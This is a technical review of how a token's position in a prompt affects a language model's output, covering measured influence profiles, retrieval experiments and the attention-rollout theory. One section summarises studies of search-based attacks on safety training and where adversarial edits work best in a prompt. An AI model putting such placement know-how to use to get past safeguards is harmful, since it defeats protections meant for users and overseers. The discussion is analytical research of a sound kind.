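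The advantages at the two ends may also have different causes. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained models to recall lists of items. A recurrent network that reads from left to right recalled the beginning of the list almost perfectly, while T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, showed no advantage for the beginning. They link the advantage for the end to the training data, which often requires a model to retrieve something it has just read.

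### Finding an answer and reacting to an edit

These retrieval experiments are often cited as support for the influence profiles, but they measure accuracy rather than output shift. In a retrieval test, researchers move a useful piece of text and check whether the model's answer is right, while in an edit test they change a token without moving any text and check whether the output changes, regardless of whether the original output was right.

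Low accuracy in the middle of a prompt implies a small output shift there in one case, when the edited token is the answer itself. Suppose a prompt contains 20 documents of 100 tokens each, and the answer is a one-token name. The model finds the name 90% of the time when it is in the first document and 60% of the time when it is in the tenth. If the model relies on the documents rather than on what it remembers from training, replacing the name can change a correct answer in at most 90% of cases in the first document and 60% in the tenth.

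Suppose that further training raises accuracy to 100% at every position. The accuracy curve is then flat, and replacing the name changes the answer wherever the name appears. But a retrieval test doesn't measure the effect of editing the other 1,999 tokens. Replacing "the" with "a" in an irrelevant document might still shift the probabilities more when the document is near the end of the prompt than when it is in the middle.

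A strong response to a token in the middle also counts as a success in a retrieval test but as a failure in a robustness test, where the token is irrelevant.

Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between their profiles and retrieval performance to future work. Chowdhury does not claim that his measure tracks retrieval accuracy either, although he argues that low influence in the middle makes retrieval there difficult. That is plausible, but the profile averages over all tokens, most of which are not what the model has to retrieve. Tokens in the middle could have little influence on average while the model still attends strongly to the one that contains the answer.

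### Where this view departs from the first

The two views mostly agree about late edits. The influence profiles have a late peak, and at 256 tokens their average position is past the middle in all ten models. The row of zeros also had its largest effect near the end.

The two views differ on how much the opening of the prompt matters. If sensitivity simply rises towards the end, the first few tokens should matter least, but if the profile is U-shaped, they should matter more than the tokens in the middle. The row of zeros can't be used to test these predictions, because an instruction came before it in the prompt.

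The early peak's importance for testing depends on its width. If most of the peak comes from the first token, which often serves as an attention sink, few testers will see it, because that token is usually part of the template in a chat prompt. If the peak extends over the first few dozen tokens, it could cover the opening instruction, and rewording that instruction could affect the output more than rewording a paragraph in the middle. The published profiles average over ordinary web passages, which rarely open with an instruction, so settling this would require actually replacing tokens in the opening lines of real prompts.

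## The view that the most sensitive place differs from prompt to prompt

An influence profile is an average over many prompts, so it may not resemble the profile of any single prompt. Suppose every prompt in a test has 200 tokens, one of which is decisive. Replacing the decisive token gives a total variation of 0.80, and replacing any other token gives 0.01. The decisive token is in the last 50 positions in 60% of the prompts and in the first 150 in the other 40%. The averaged profile is then about 0.012 over the first 150 positions and 0.019 over the last 50, which suggests a mild recency effect, even though each prompt has a single large peak and 40% of those peaks are outside the last 50 positions.

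The third view is that the most sensitive position differs from one real prompt to another, so a token's role in its prompt matters more than its position. The averaged profiles behind the other two views can't rule this out.

### Tokens that carry the decision

Negations, names, numbers and question words are the obvious candidates for decisive tokens. For example, a prompt might give a page of hotel rules that includes "Guests may not bring dogs" and then ask whether dogs are allowed. Deleting "not" would reverse the correct answer wherever the rule appears on the page, while replacing "bring" with "take" would leave it unchanged.

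*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLADDER, a program that generates yes/no questions about cause and effect. Many of its questions give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment would increase (or, in other versions, decrease) that probability. Comparing these two numbers and checking whether the question uses "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time, even when the question contains seven probabilities. Swapping "increase" for "decrease" therefore reverses the correct answer, while a small change to one of the other five probabilities should rarely affect it.

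However, changing a token that determines the correct answer may not change the model's answer. In the code test described earlier, Llama 3 8B Instruct usually kept its answer although the edit had changed the correct one. When Clarke and colleagues removed whole passages that a formal solution needs (the background conditions and the description of what causes what), the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But they also report that omitting seemingly incidental tokens from particular questions can change the models' answers dramatically. A tester therefore can't reliably find the sensitive token by working out which parts of the prompt a careful person would need.

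(A small fall in accuracy can also hide some changed answers. If a model gets 95 of 100 yes/no questions right before the cut and 93 after it, it may have changed two answers, or it may have lost seven correct answers and gained five.)

### Influential words with little meaning

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, measured the influence of individual words on individual predictions. They let a model write out its reasoning, stopped at a chosen word, deleted one earlier word and compared the next-token distributions with and without it. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

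$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

which, unlike KL divergence, gives the same value when $P$ and $Q$ swap places.

Jiang and colleagues plot how much deleting each word affects two predictions by Qwen 3.5 4B. In both cases, the effect has isolated spikes instead of shrinking smoothly with distance from the prediction, and some distant words have more influence than nearby ones. Two examples can't show how common this is. Recent words could also still have more influence on average, because a curve averaged over thousands of predictions could rise smoothly towards the end of the prompt.

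The influential words were often unremarkable. In one example, deleting "and" cut the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant", which stayed at 12.1%, became the top prediction. The two words had been only 2.3 percentage points apart, so a modest shift was enough to change the top prediction. Some of the effect may come from the changed distances between the remaining words rather than from the loss of "and" itself.

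Jiang and colleagues call a word a pivot word if deleting it changes the model's top prediction and the word the model wrote is the top prediction either with or without the deleted word. They asked the same model whether deleting each pivot word would change its prediction. Across three question sets, two Qwen models wrongly answered "no" for 31.3% to 79.7% of the pivot words, and two Gemma models did so for 10.7% to 46.4%. Human annotators looked at 150 of the pivot words for which Qwen 3.5 4B had answered "no" and agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning step.

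Some sensitive tokens are words whose meaning determines the decision, but a substantial share are words like "and", which neither people nor the model would identify as sensitive. This is evidence against the idea that a token's sensitivity depends on its meaning.

These flips change one word of the reasoning and may leave the final answer unchanged. Jiang and colleagues therefore deleted each word of the original prompt in turn and measured how much the average log-probability of the whole response changed. The most influential words were often numbers needed for the calculation, as expected from the decision-token idea. They then suppressed the most influential of the prompt words that the model classified as irrelevant and generated the response again. Accuracy rose by up to 8.9 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark, so a single apparently irrelevant word can affect final answers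 too.

### Replacing a word in the first or second half of a template

Liu and Chu's experiment, which also linked position to model size, compares early and late edits directly. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets (ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA) and put them into the same template. The template tells the model that it is a very helpful AI assistant, gives the question and options, asks for the best option, and then ends with "Answer:".

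The early edits replaced "helpful" with "useful", "smart" or "friendly". The late edits replaced one word in the closing instruction, for example "correct" with "suitable" or "option" with "letter". The question and its options come between these two places, so the causal mask allows only an early edit to change the model's vectors for the question.

They tested eleven models from four families, none with more than about 4 billion parameters, and measured how far each edit moved the model's internal vectors, or hidden states. They plot the results as curves across the layers and give no table of values, but their appendix describes the pattern for each family:

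| Family | Larger change from late edits | Larger change from early edits | About equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M, 1B, 1.4B | – | – |
| GPT-2 | large | small, medium | – |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5B, 1.8B | 4B | – |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | – | 3B |

Late edits caused the larger change in seven models and early edits in three. Liu and Chu write in the main text that sensitivity shifts from late edits to early ones as models grow in both the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Their appendix supports a full reversal only for Qwen1.5, since the larger Llama model responded about equally to both. With increasing size, sensitivity shifted toward late edits in GPT-2 and didn't change in Pythia. Liu and Chu attribute the differences between families to training data and objectives, but they didn't test this. It would be risky to conclude from one clear reversal that today's much larger models are most sensitive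 to early edits.

The experiment also doesn't show that the sensitive place differs from prompt to prompt, because every question had the same template and the results are averages over the questions. The comparison is between models. Each half was tested with only a handful of replacements, so part of the contrast may come from the words themselves rather than their position. For example, calling the assistant "friendly" probably affects a multiple-choice answer less than asking for a "letter" instead of an "option".

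### What Liu and Chu's bound measures

Liu and Chu compare hidden states because of an upper bound on the change in the log-probability of the correct answer $y$. Let $h_0$ be a hidden state for the original prompt, $h_1$ the corresponding one for the edited prompt, and $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \cdot \Delta h,$$

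where $\pi$ is the model's output probability. The right-hand side is a dot product, which equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the size of the change is at most about

$$\| \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \| \cdot \| \Delta h \| .$$

The bound comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The early and late edits start from the same prompt and share the same gradient, so the edit with the larger $\|\Delta h\|$ has the higher bound. The comparison of the two halves therefore uses $\|\Delta h\|$ alone.

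An edit with a higher bound can still shift the output less. Suppose the gradient has length 0.05. An early edit moves the hidden state by 40 at an angle with cosine 0.1, and a late edit moves it by 20 with cosine 0.5. The bounds are 2.0 for the early edit and 1.0 for the late one, but the predicted changes in log-probability are 0.2 and 0.5. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular (the cosine is typically about 0.02 for 2,500 dimensions), so the bound can be much larger than the actual change.

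The bound is also approximate, because the derivation drops the higher-order terms. These terms are negligible if $\Delta h$ is small. But in one example with Llama 3.2 3B and rewordings of the whole prompt, the length of $\Delta h$ grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

As one of two arguments that the bound is still informative about the output, Liu and Chu report that within each model family, models with a higher average bound switched more often between right and wrong answers when the template changed. But this compares whole models, not places in a prompt.

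Their other argument is an experiment in which they overwrote the hidden state for one wording with that for another, partway through the model. For Qwen1.5 4B on ARC Challenge, the average difference in log-probability between the two wordings was 2.49, a factor of about 12 in the probability of the correct answer. The difference fell to 1.66 when they overwrote the state a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 at halfway, and to 0.73 at three quarters.

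So changes in the hidden state do cause changes in the output. But if the overwritten state had contained everything the later layers use, the two outputs would have been identical. They weren't, so part of the difference must have reached the output another way, presumably through the vectors at other positions, and $\|\Delta h\|$ doesn't measure that part.

Another result from Liu and Chu fits badly with the idea that names and numbers matter most. They put the questions into 12 templates and estimated how much of the variation in the next token's score came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for much more in nine of the eleven models. But some templates end with "Answer" and a colon, while others end right after the last option, so the models may have been predicting different kinds of next token regardless of the question.

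### Harmful sentences in a long input

The most sensitive place may also depend on the task. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct a numbered list of sentences and asked which were harmful (toxic, offensive or hateful, depending on the dataset).

In the position test, each list was 1,500 tokens long, and harmful sentences made up a quarter of it. The researchers placed these sentences in the first, middle or last third of the list, or spread them throughout, and drew 128 random lists for each setting. The models generally detected harmful sentences best at the beginning, less well in the middle and worst at the end. On two of the three datasets, however, Mistral did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning.

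This order is the reverse of a recency effect, and it doesn't fit a U-shape either. But like the retrieval experiments described earlier, the test measures accuracy, not output shift, so it indicates at most how much edits to the harmful sentences themselves would matter. The edit was also much larger than a one-token change. Harmful sentences made up a quarter of the list and were all placed in one third of it, so they filled three quarters of that third.

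The set-up may have favoured early sentences too. The instruction came before the list, so the first sentences were closest to it. The models also had to give the sentence numbers in ascending order, so a model that stopped too soon would have missed later sentences.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that models detected a smaller share of the harmful sentences in a list when the number of harmful sentences stayed fixed and the number of harmless ones grew. The share detected also fell in longer lists when the proportion of harmful sentences stayed fixed. Comparing an early sentence in a short prompt with a late one in a long prompt would therefore mix an effect of position with an effect of length.

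### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Two studies of attacks on safety training looked for the most effective place in a prompt to put edits found by search. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) found that neither the start nor the end of the prompt was consistently more effective across the models it tested. In *SlotGCG* (2026), the most effective place varied widely across 50 prompts and was never the end.

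These results seem to contradict the view that late edits matter most, but they concern a different quantity. Let $s_i(v)$ be the output shift when token $v$ replaces the token at position $i$, and let $V$ be the set of possible replacements. A test with random edits estimates the average

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} s_i(v),$$

while a search tries to find the maximum, $\max_{v \in V} s_i(v)$.

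Averaging over random edits and searching for the replacement with the largest effect can rank positions differently. Suppose there are 1,000 possible replacements at each position. At a late position, every replacement changes the output distribution by a total variation distance of 0.10. At an early position, 999 replacements change it by 0.01 and one changes it by 0.60. The average is 0.10 at the late position and about 0.011 at the early one, so random edits make the late position look about nine times as sensitive. A search that finds the largest effect gets 0.10 at the late position and 0.60 at the early one. A tester who tried 100 different random replacements at the early position would have a 90% chance of missing the one with the large effect.

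A search can find an effective edit even at a position where most edits have little effect, especially when it can change several tokens together. It may also miss the best edit, and then a difference between two positions partly reflects how hard it was to search at each one.

The finding that the end is "never the most effective place" is also weaker than it sounds. If each of 50 prompts had 20 equally good places, the end would come first in only two or three prompts on average, and there would be about an 8% chance that it never came first. The end could also come a close second every time. To judge how weak the end is, one would need to know how far it falls short of the best place as well as how often it comes first.

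*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) gives some evidence on how far searching for an effective edit can make up for its distance from the output. Fort searched for changes to the vectors of a prompt's first tokens that would make a model produce a chosen continuation. In Pythia 70M, a very small model, changing one token's vector could determine about 24 output tokens. This number didn't visibly fall until about 100 random tokens separated the changed vector from the output, and then it declined with the logarithm of the distance, to about 8 output tokens at a distance of 2,000 tokens.

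Under the power law described earlier, with an exponent of 0.85, a token's typical influence falls by a factor of about 13 between 100 and 2,000 places from the end, while the reach of Fort's searched changes fell by a factor of three over the same range. Distance seems to weaken searched changes much less than typical ones, although the two studies measure different outcomes.

Fort's search could choose any vector, including ones that correspond to no token. Replacing actual tokens gave far less control, and determining one output token took about eight replaced tokens. He also changed only the first tokens of the prompt, so the distance to the output and the length of the prompt increased together. His results show that a change found by search at the start of a prompt can still strongly affect output far away, but they don't show whether the same search would have had a stronger effect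 near the end.

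## Whether the architecture alone favours late tokens

Nearly all the measurements so far come from trained models, so a strong response to late tokens could come from the way any transformer passes information between positions or from something the model learned from its training text. The difference matters to testers because an architectural effect should appear in every model of the same design, while a learned one may change with further training.

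Several researchers have tried to isolate the architectural part by reducing a transformer to a system that only moves influence between positions.

### The rollout model

In this simplified system, each layer is a square table of weights. Row $i$ holds the share that each position contributes to position $i$'s new vector. The attention matrix $A$ is one such table: its rows add up to one, and the causal mask sets every entry for a later position to zero. The residual path corresponds to another table, the identity matrix $I$, in which every position draws only on itself. Herasimchyk and colleagues mix the two:

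$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}.$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the weight of attention in layer $t$. At $\lambda_t = 1$ the attention update replaces the old vector completely, and at $\lambda_t = 0$ the layer leaves the vector unchanged.

Multiplying the tables of all $T$ layers gives

$$P = R^{(T)} R^{(T-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}.$$

The last row of $P$ is the *rollout*, an estimate of each input token's influence on the vector that produces the prediction. Its entries add up to one, so it can be compared directly with a measured influence profile.

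A token's rollout weight in the last row is the probability that a random walk ends on that token. The walk starts at the last position in the top layer and takes one step for each layer on the way down. At each step it stays put with probability $1-\lambda_t$, and otherwise moves from its current position $i$ to position $j$ with probability $A_{ij}$, where $j$ can equal $i$ because attention includes the current position. The mask prevents steps towards the end of the prompt, so a walk that reaches the first token stays there.

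### Four tokens and two layers

Take a prompt of four tokens and a model with two layers. With uniform attention, each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, so the last position gives each token a quarter. One layer down, the first position draws entirely on token 1, the second position draws half on it, the third a third and the fourth a quarter. Without a residual path, token 1 therefore has a weight of

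$$\tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14\right) \approx 0.52,$$

while token 4 has only $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 \approx 0.06$.

With $\lambda = 0.2$ in both layers, the walk stays on the residual path twice with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$, uses attention once with probability 0.32, and uses it twice with probability 0.04. Token 4 gets $0.64 + 0.32 \times 0.25 + 0.04 \times 0.0625 \approx 0.723$, and token 1 gets $0.32 \times 0.25 + 0.04 \times 0.52 \approx 0.101$.

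In the final case, the attention weight halves with each step of distance, so the last position divides its attention in the proportions 1:2:4:8. The table gives the results with and without a residual path.

| Attention | λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Halved per step | 1 | 0.185 | 0.236 | 0.295 | 0.284 |
| Uniform | 0.2 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.723 |
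| Halved per step | 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.097 | 0.822 |

The residual path explains most of the last token's weight in the bottom two rows. It also narrows the gap between token 3 and token 1, but with uniform attention token 3 still has less influence. Token 3 has more influence than token 1 only when attention favours near tokens. This matters for chat prompts, where the last token belongs to the template and the latest token a tester can edit is a few tokens earlier.

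### Three forces

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the patterns in this example also hold for other attention matrices that meet one condition. For any cutoff in the prompt, an earlier position must place at least as much of its attention before the cutoff as a later position does. Uniform attention meets this condition, and the averaged matrices they use for real models nearly do. Those matrices violate it in about 0.42% of comparisons for the RoPE models and at most one in a million for the ALiBi models.

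Under this condition, adding a layer can only move influence towards the start of the prompt or leave it where it is, because the causal mask prevents the walk from stepping forward. Strengthening the residual path, which means lowering $\lambda_t$, keeps influence near the end. A positional encoding that favours near tokens also moves influence towards the end, because it makes each backward step shorter on average.

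These results concern direction, and the balance between the forces can produce many shapes. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample to the idea that the shape must be a U. The last token directs 98% of its attention to the middle token, which directs 99% of its own attention to itself. In a version of the model with many small attention steps, the three tokens end up with weights of about 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. The middle token therefore has the most influence, even though the attention matrix satisfies the condition.

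### Why attention alone ends at the first token

Wu and colleagues prove that when nothing opposes the mask's effect, as in a model made only of causal attention layers, the rollout converges to the first token as the number of layers grows. They assume that the query and key matrices and the products of the value matrices stay within fixed bounds, so that scores can't grow without limit.

The proof uses the fact that a softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero. If the scores are bounded, every permitted attention weight is at least some small number $\varepsilon$. At each layer, a walk that hasn't reached the first token therefore has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of jumping there, and once there it stays. The weight remaining on a later token $j$ after $t$ layers is at most a constant times $(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$, which shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows.

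In the four-token example with uniform attention, the first token's share rises from 0.52 after two layers to 0.997 after ten. Wu and colleagues also show that limiting each position to a window of nearby tokens slows this rise but doesn't prevent it, because later positions can still reach the first token in several hops.

Measured profiles of trained models with dozens of layers don't look like this, and Wu and colleagues called the discrepancy an open problem. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that the theorem leaves out the residual path. In their version, the outcome depends on the total amount of mixing, $\sum_t \lambda_t$. Later tokens keep some of their weight if this sum stays finite as layers are added, but all the weight still collapses onto the first token if the sum grows without limit.

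A residual path alone therefore isn't enough to favour late tokens. With uniform attention and $\lambda = 0.2$ in every layer, the first of the four tokens has 92% of the weight after 32 layers, and the last has less than 1%. If $\lambda$ instead starts at 0.2 and halves with every layer, its sum over the layers never exceeds 0.4, and the last token keeps about 73% of the weight however many layers the model has.

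The reply settles the question more for the simplified model than for real ones. Every real model has a finite number of layers, so its total mixing is finite. The theorem can't show whether that total is small enough to protect late tokens, and finding out requires measuring $\lambda$.

### ALiBi and a peak before the end

Wu and colleagues show that under ALiBi's distance penalty, with slope $m$, the attention weight in a single layer lies between two constant multiples of

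$$e^{-m(i-j)}.$$

With a slope of $m = 0.5$, each additional step of distance cuts this factor by 39%. The slope differs between heads, so some heads attend much further back than others.

Several layers together behave differently from one. A walk can cover a distance $x$ in many ways, for example in one jump or in several short ones, and the number of ways grows with both the distance and the number of layers. For an attention-only model, Wu and colleagues find that the total weight at distance $x$ is of the order of

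$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx},$$

where $t$ is the number of layers minus one. The binomial coefficient counts the ways of dividing $x$ single steps among the layers, and the exponential is the penalty for covering the distance. Their product peaks at about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}.$$

The second row of the table above is a small example of this. Halving per step corresponds to $m = \ln 2$, so $e^m - 1 = 1$, and with two layers the formula puts the peak one token before the last. This matches the row, where token 3 has slightly more weight than token 4. In a 32-layer model, the formula puts the peak about 48 tokens from the end for $m = 0.5$ and nearly 300 for $m = 0.1$.

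An encoding that favours the nearest token in every layer can therefore favour a more distant one overall. But the formula leaves out the residual path and uses the same slope throughout, so the most sensitive position in a real prompt is unlikely to be exactly 48 tokens from the end. A strong residual path would restore much of the last token's weight.

### Whether RoPE makes attention decay

RoPE subtracts nothing from the score. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. If one pair rotates by an angle $\theta$ per token, its contribution to the score is

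$$\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\big((i-j)\theta - \phi\big),$$

where $q$ and $k$ are the two-number parts of the query and key, and $\phi$ is the angle between them before rotation. The distance $i-j$ appears in this formula, but nothing in it requires a decline. If $\phi = 0$, the contribution is highest at distance zero. If $\phi = 100\theta$, it is highest at a distance of 100 tokens.

Su and colleagues, who introduced RoPE in 2021, expected it to weaken the connection between distant tokens. This is reasonable if every pair starts out aligned, with $\phi = 0$. As the distance between tokens grows, the fast pairs soon point in all directions and cancel, while the slow pairs cancel only at much greater distances. With speeds spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1/10,000 radian per token, the average cosine is about 0.97 at a distance of one token, 0.44 at 100 and 0.19 at 1,000.

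In *Round and Round We Go!* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues dispute that decay is what makes RoPE useful. Wu and colleagues cite their observation that language models rely mostly on the slowly rotating pairs, and use it to simplify their own analysis. They consider only the slowest pair and assume that queries and keys are nearly aligned. The attention weight then does decay, in proportion to roughly

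$$e^{-c(i-j)^2\theta^2},$$

for some constant $c$. But the slowest pair turns by only about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. At a distance of 1,000 tokens the exponent is $-0.01c$, so with $c = 5$ the weight falls by 5%. In a prompt of a few hundred tokens, this form of decay is negligible.

The argument also fails if queries and keys aren't aligned. Chowdhury considers a network with random weights, in which a query is equally likely to point in any direction. RoPE's rotation then changes nothing on average, so it gives no preference to near tokens. He confirmed this by removing RoPE from an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 0.5B, which barely changed how the positions ranked by influence (a rank correlation of 0.99).

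RoPE allows a model to favour near tokens but doesn't force it to. Whether attention decays with distance depends on the queries and keys the model learns.

Some trained models do seem to learn such a preference. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) attributes recency in Llama and GPT-J, which both use RoPE, to the effect of position on attention scores. The paper tested this by reducing the positional term in the heads that read worked examples from the prompt, then changing the order of the examples. With this term reduced, accuracy varied less between orders in all ten combinations of model and dataset. In Llama, for example, the standard deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.15 on one dataset and from 0.42 to 0.39 on another. Often most of the variation remained, and that remainder must have other causes.

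### LayerNorm

Transformers usually rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer uses it, an operation called *LayerNorm*. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* that this alone can create a preference for recent tokens. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, the result concerns attention scores in the second layer of a simplified model with very long vectors, and it also holds with residual connections.

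Suppose the tokens have random, unrelated vectors of length 1, and the first layer has uniform attention and no residual path. After that layer, position $j$ holds the average of the first $j$ token vectors, which has a length of about $1/\sqrt{j}$. The dot product between the averages at position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is about $1/i$ for every $j$, because later averages share more tokens with the average at position $i$ but are shorter, and the two effects cancel. If the second layer uses these dot products as its scores, those scores don't favour any position.

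LayerNorm removes the difference in length, and only the overlap remains:

$$\frac{1/i}{\sqrt{1/i}\,\sqrt{1/j}} = \sqrt{\frac{j}{i}}.$$

Position 100 now has a similarity of about 0.995 with position 99, 0.71 with position 50 and 0.10 with position 1. The second layer therefore favours recent positions even without positional encoding.

The calculation assumes that the query and key matrices give similar vectors high scores. With independent random matrices, similar vectors are equally likely to get high or low scores. Chowdhury can therefore leave normalisation out of his account of untrained networks without contradicting Kim and colleagues. If LayerNorm causes recency bias in real models, it probably does so only after training has shaped those matrices.

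Kim and colleagues' result is also about attention scores in one layer, not about influence on the output. Herasimchyk and colleagues don't model normalisation separately, and argue that their model predicts measured influence well enough without it.

### What an untrained network does

An untrained network is the best place to look for the effect of the architecture alone. Its attention is nearly uniform, since random queries and keys produce scores close to zero. If $\lambda$ is also the same in every layer, the rollout has an exact formula, which Chowdhury derives for long prompts. For a model with $H$ layers and a token at the fraction $x$ of the prompt's length, the density of influence is

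$$\rho(x) = (1-\lambda)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\lambda^r(1-\lambda)^{H-r}\,\frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}.$$

The first term is a spike on the last token. It comes from walks that use the residual path in every layer. Each term in the sum covers the walks that use attention in exactly $r$ layers. The logarithm grows as $x$ approaches zero, which produces the early peak.

For example, with 24 layers, a prompt of 2,048 tokens and $\lambda = 0.2$, the last token has about 0.5% of the influence, and a token 1% of the way into the prompt has about 0.7%. A token halfway through has about 0.007%, roughly a hundredth of either. The token just before the last has only about 0.001%.

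This is a U-shape of an odd kind, because its lowest point is right next to the end and its late side is a single token wide. For a tester who edits anything except the last token, an untrained network has primacy and no recency at all. Longer prompts also make the contrast sharper, since the spike on the last token keeps its size while the other tokens share the rest among more positions. (The continuity theorem exempts the last token for a similar reason.)

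The formula fits the untrained Qwen2 network closely, with a rank correlation of 0.99 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.02. Chowdhury also found the same general shape in untrained GPT-2 models, which use a different positional encoding.

He describes the middle of the prompt as a dead zone whose influence is of the order of $1/(H-1)!$, which is less than one part in $10^{22}$ for 24 layers. This figure comes from the version without a residual path. With a residual path, the middle is still weak but has far more influence, because the walks that use attention only once contribute $H\lambda(1-\lambda)^{H-1}$ at every position. In the example above, that is about 0.03, where 1 would be an even share.

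Chowdhury concludes that the U-shape is inevitable in deep models of this kind. Huan and Yuan (2026) are more cautious in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. They treat the layers as a continuous flow and trace sensitivity backwards from the output, which lets them allow for non-uniform attention. In their analysis, the causal mask can strengthen early positions and the residual path can preserve a concentration of sensitivity near the end, but neither guarantees a U-shape, which also requires particular conditions on the model's weights, the data and the way the model reads out its answer.

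Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that the residual path carries late sensitivity back through the layers but doesn't create it. When a model predicts the next token from the last vector alone, sensitivity starts out entirely at the last position, so the open question is how much of it remains there after passing back through the layers. Their results are mostly conditional theorems. They note that their simulations used only 48 positions and four-number vectors, with uniform attention, and made no comparison with trained models.

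The two conclusions are compatible if Chowdhury's is limited to what he proves, which is that uniform attention with a residual path gives high values at both ends. Trained attention isn't uniform, and the formula doesn't guarantee that training preserves this shape.

### How well the rollout predicts trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the rollout on the ten trained models whose influence profiles they had measured. To do so they needed a value of $\lambda$ for each layer, and they calculated it from the lengths of the vectors:

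$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|X^{(t)}\| + \|\mathrm{Attn}\| - \|X^{(t-1)}\|}{2\,\|X^{(t)}\|}.$$

$X^{(t-1)}$ and $X^{(t)}$ are the vectors before and after the attention update $\mathrm{Attn}$. Suppose the old vectors have a total length of 10 and the update has a length of 2. If they point in the same direction, the new length is 12 and $\lambda$ is 0.17. If they are perpendicular, $\lambda$ is 0.11, and if they point in opposite directions, it is 0. The formula therefore assigns attention a smaller contribution when the update cancels part of the old vectors.

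For ALiBi models, researchers set all content scores to zero, keeping only the mask and the fixed distance penalties. This does not work for RoPE models, because rotating a zero vector leaves it at zero, so attention becomes uniform. There, they instead measured how much each position contributed to the attention update on real text and averaged the results over many passages.

They compared the resulting rollouts with the gradient profiles on three collections of text, giving 30 combinations of model and dataset at 256 tokens. The Wasserstein distance averaged 0.09, equivalent to moving the influence about 23 positions. Attention-only rollout ($\lambda = 1$) averaged 0.62, and an older method that weights attention and the residual path equally ($\lambda = 0.5$) averaged 0.60.

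Both alternatives put nearly all the influence on the first token, so they were easy to beat. A flat profile would have been a harder comparison. On the web passages, the average position of the influence was 0.08 to 0.16 past the middle, so a flat profile must be at least that far from the measured one, and it could be much further. Without a comparison to a flat profile, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from predicting the shape and how much from avoiding collapse onto the first token.

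The best individual results are more convincing. With attention matrices that contained no information about content, the distances on web text were 0.03 for Falcon 7B and 0.02 for MPT 30B, both ALiBi models. The distance for MPT 7B was 0.15, so the construction doesn't work equally well for all models.

At 2,048 tokens, the measured values of $\lambda$ still gave the best results for every model. The advantage over equal weighting was small for some models (0.14 against 0.15 for the smaller BLOOM model) and large for others (0.06 against 0.74 for Qwen2.5 32B).

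The fit also depends heavily on which reasonable formula is used for $\lambda$, although Herasimchyk and colleagues didn't tune any number to match the profiles. When they used a simpler ratio of the two lengths, the average distance on web text rose from 0.10 to 0.24. The fit got worse for all five RoPE models but better for three of the five ALiBi models.

A more basic objection is that $\lambda$ comes from trained models. Chowdhury argued that the first version of the paper couldn't isolate the effect of the architecture because its theory included trained values. The current version still measures $\lambda$ in trained models, and for RoPE it also takes the attention contributions from them. It shows that the balance between attention and the residual path, together with average attention, largely determines the average profile, but not that the profile would exist without training.

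### Rescaling attention

The 30 comparisons only test whether two curves match. Herasimchyk and colleagues also changed six models to see whether influence moved as the rollout predicts. They multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 and left the residual path unchanged. Weaker attention means a lower $\lambda$, which should reduce the influence of the first 26 positions and increase that of the last 26, and stronger attention should do the reverse.

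Testing two factors at both ends of the prompt in six models gives 24 comparisons. The change was in the predicted direction in all 24, but in four it was small enough that the 95% confidence interval included zero.

The changes were mostly smaller than predicted. In the smaller BLOOM model, weakening attention was predicted to raise the last 26 positions' share of influence by 8.4 percentage points, but raised it by only 2.3. In Falcon, the predicted rise was about 6 points and the measured rise was 0.2. Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that the change in one layer also alters attention in later layers, an effect the prediction does not include.

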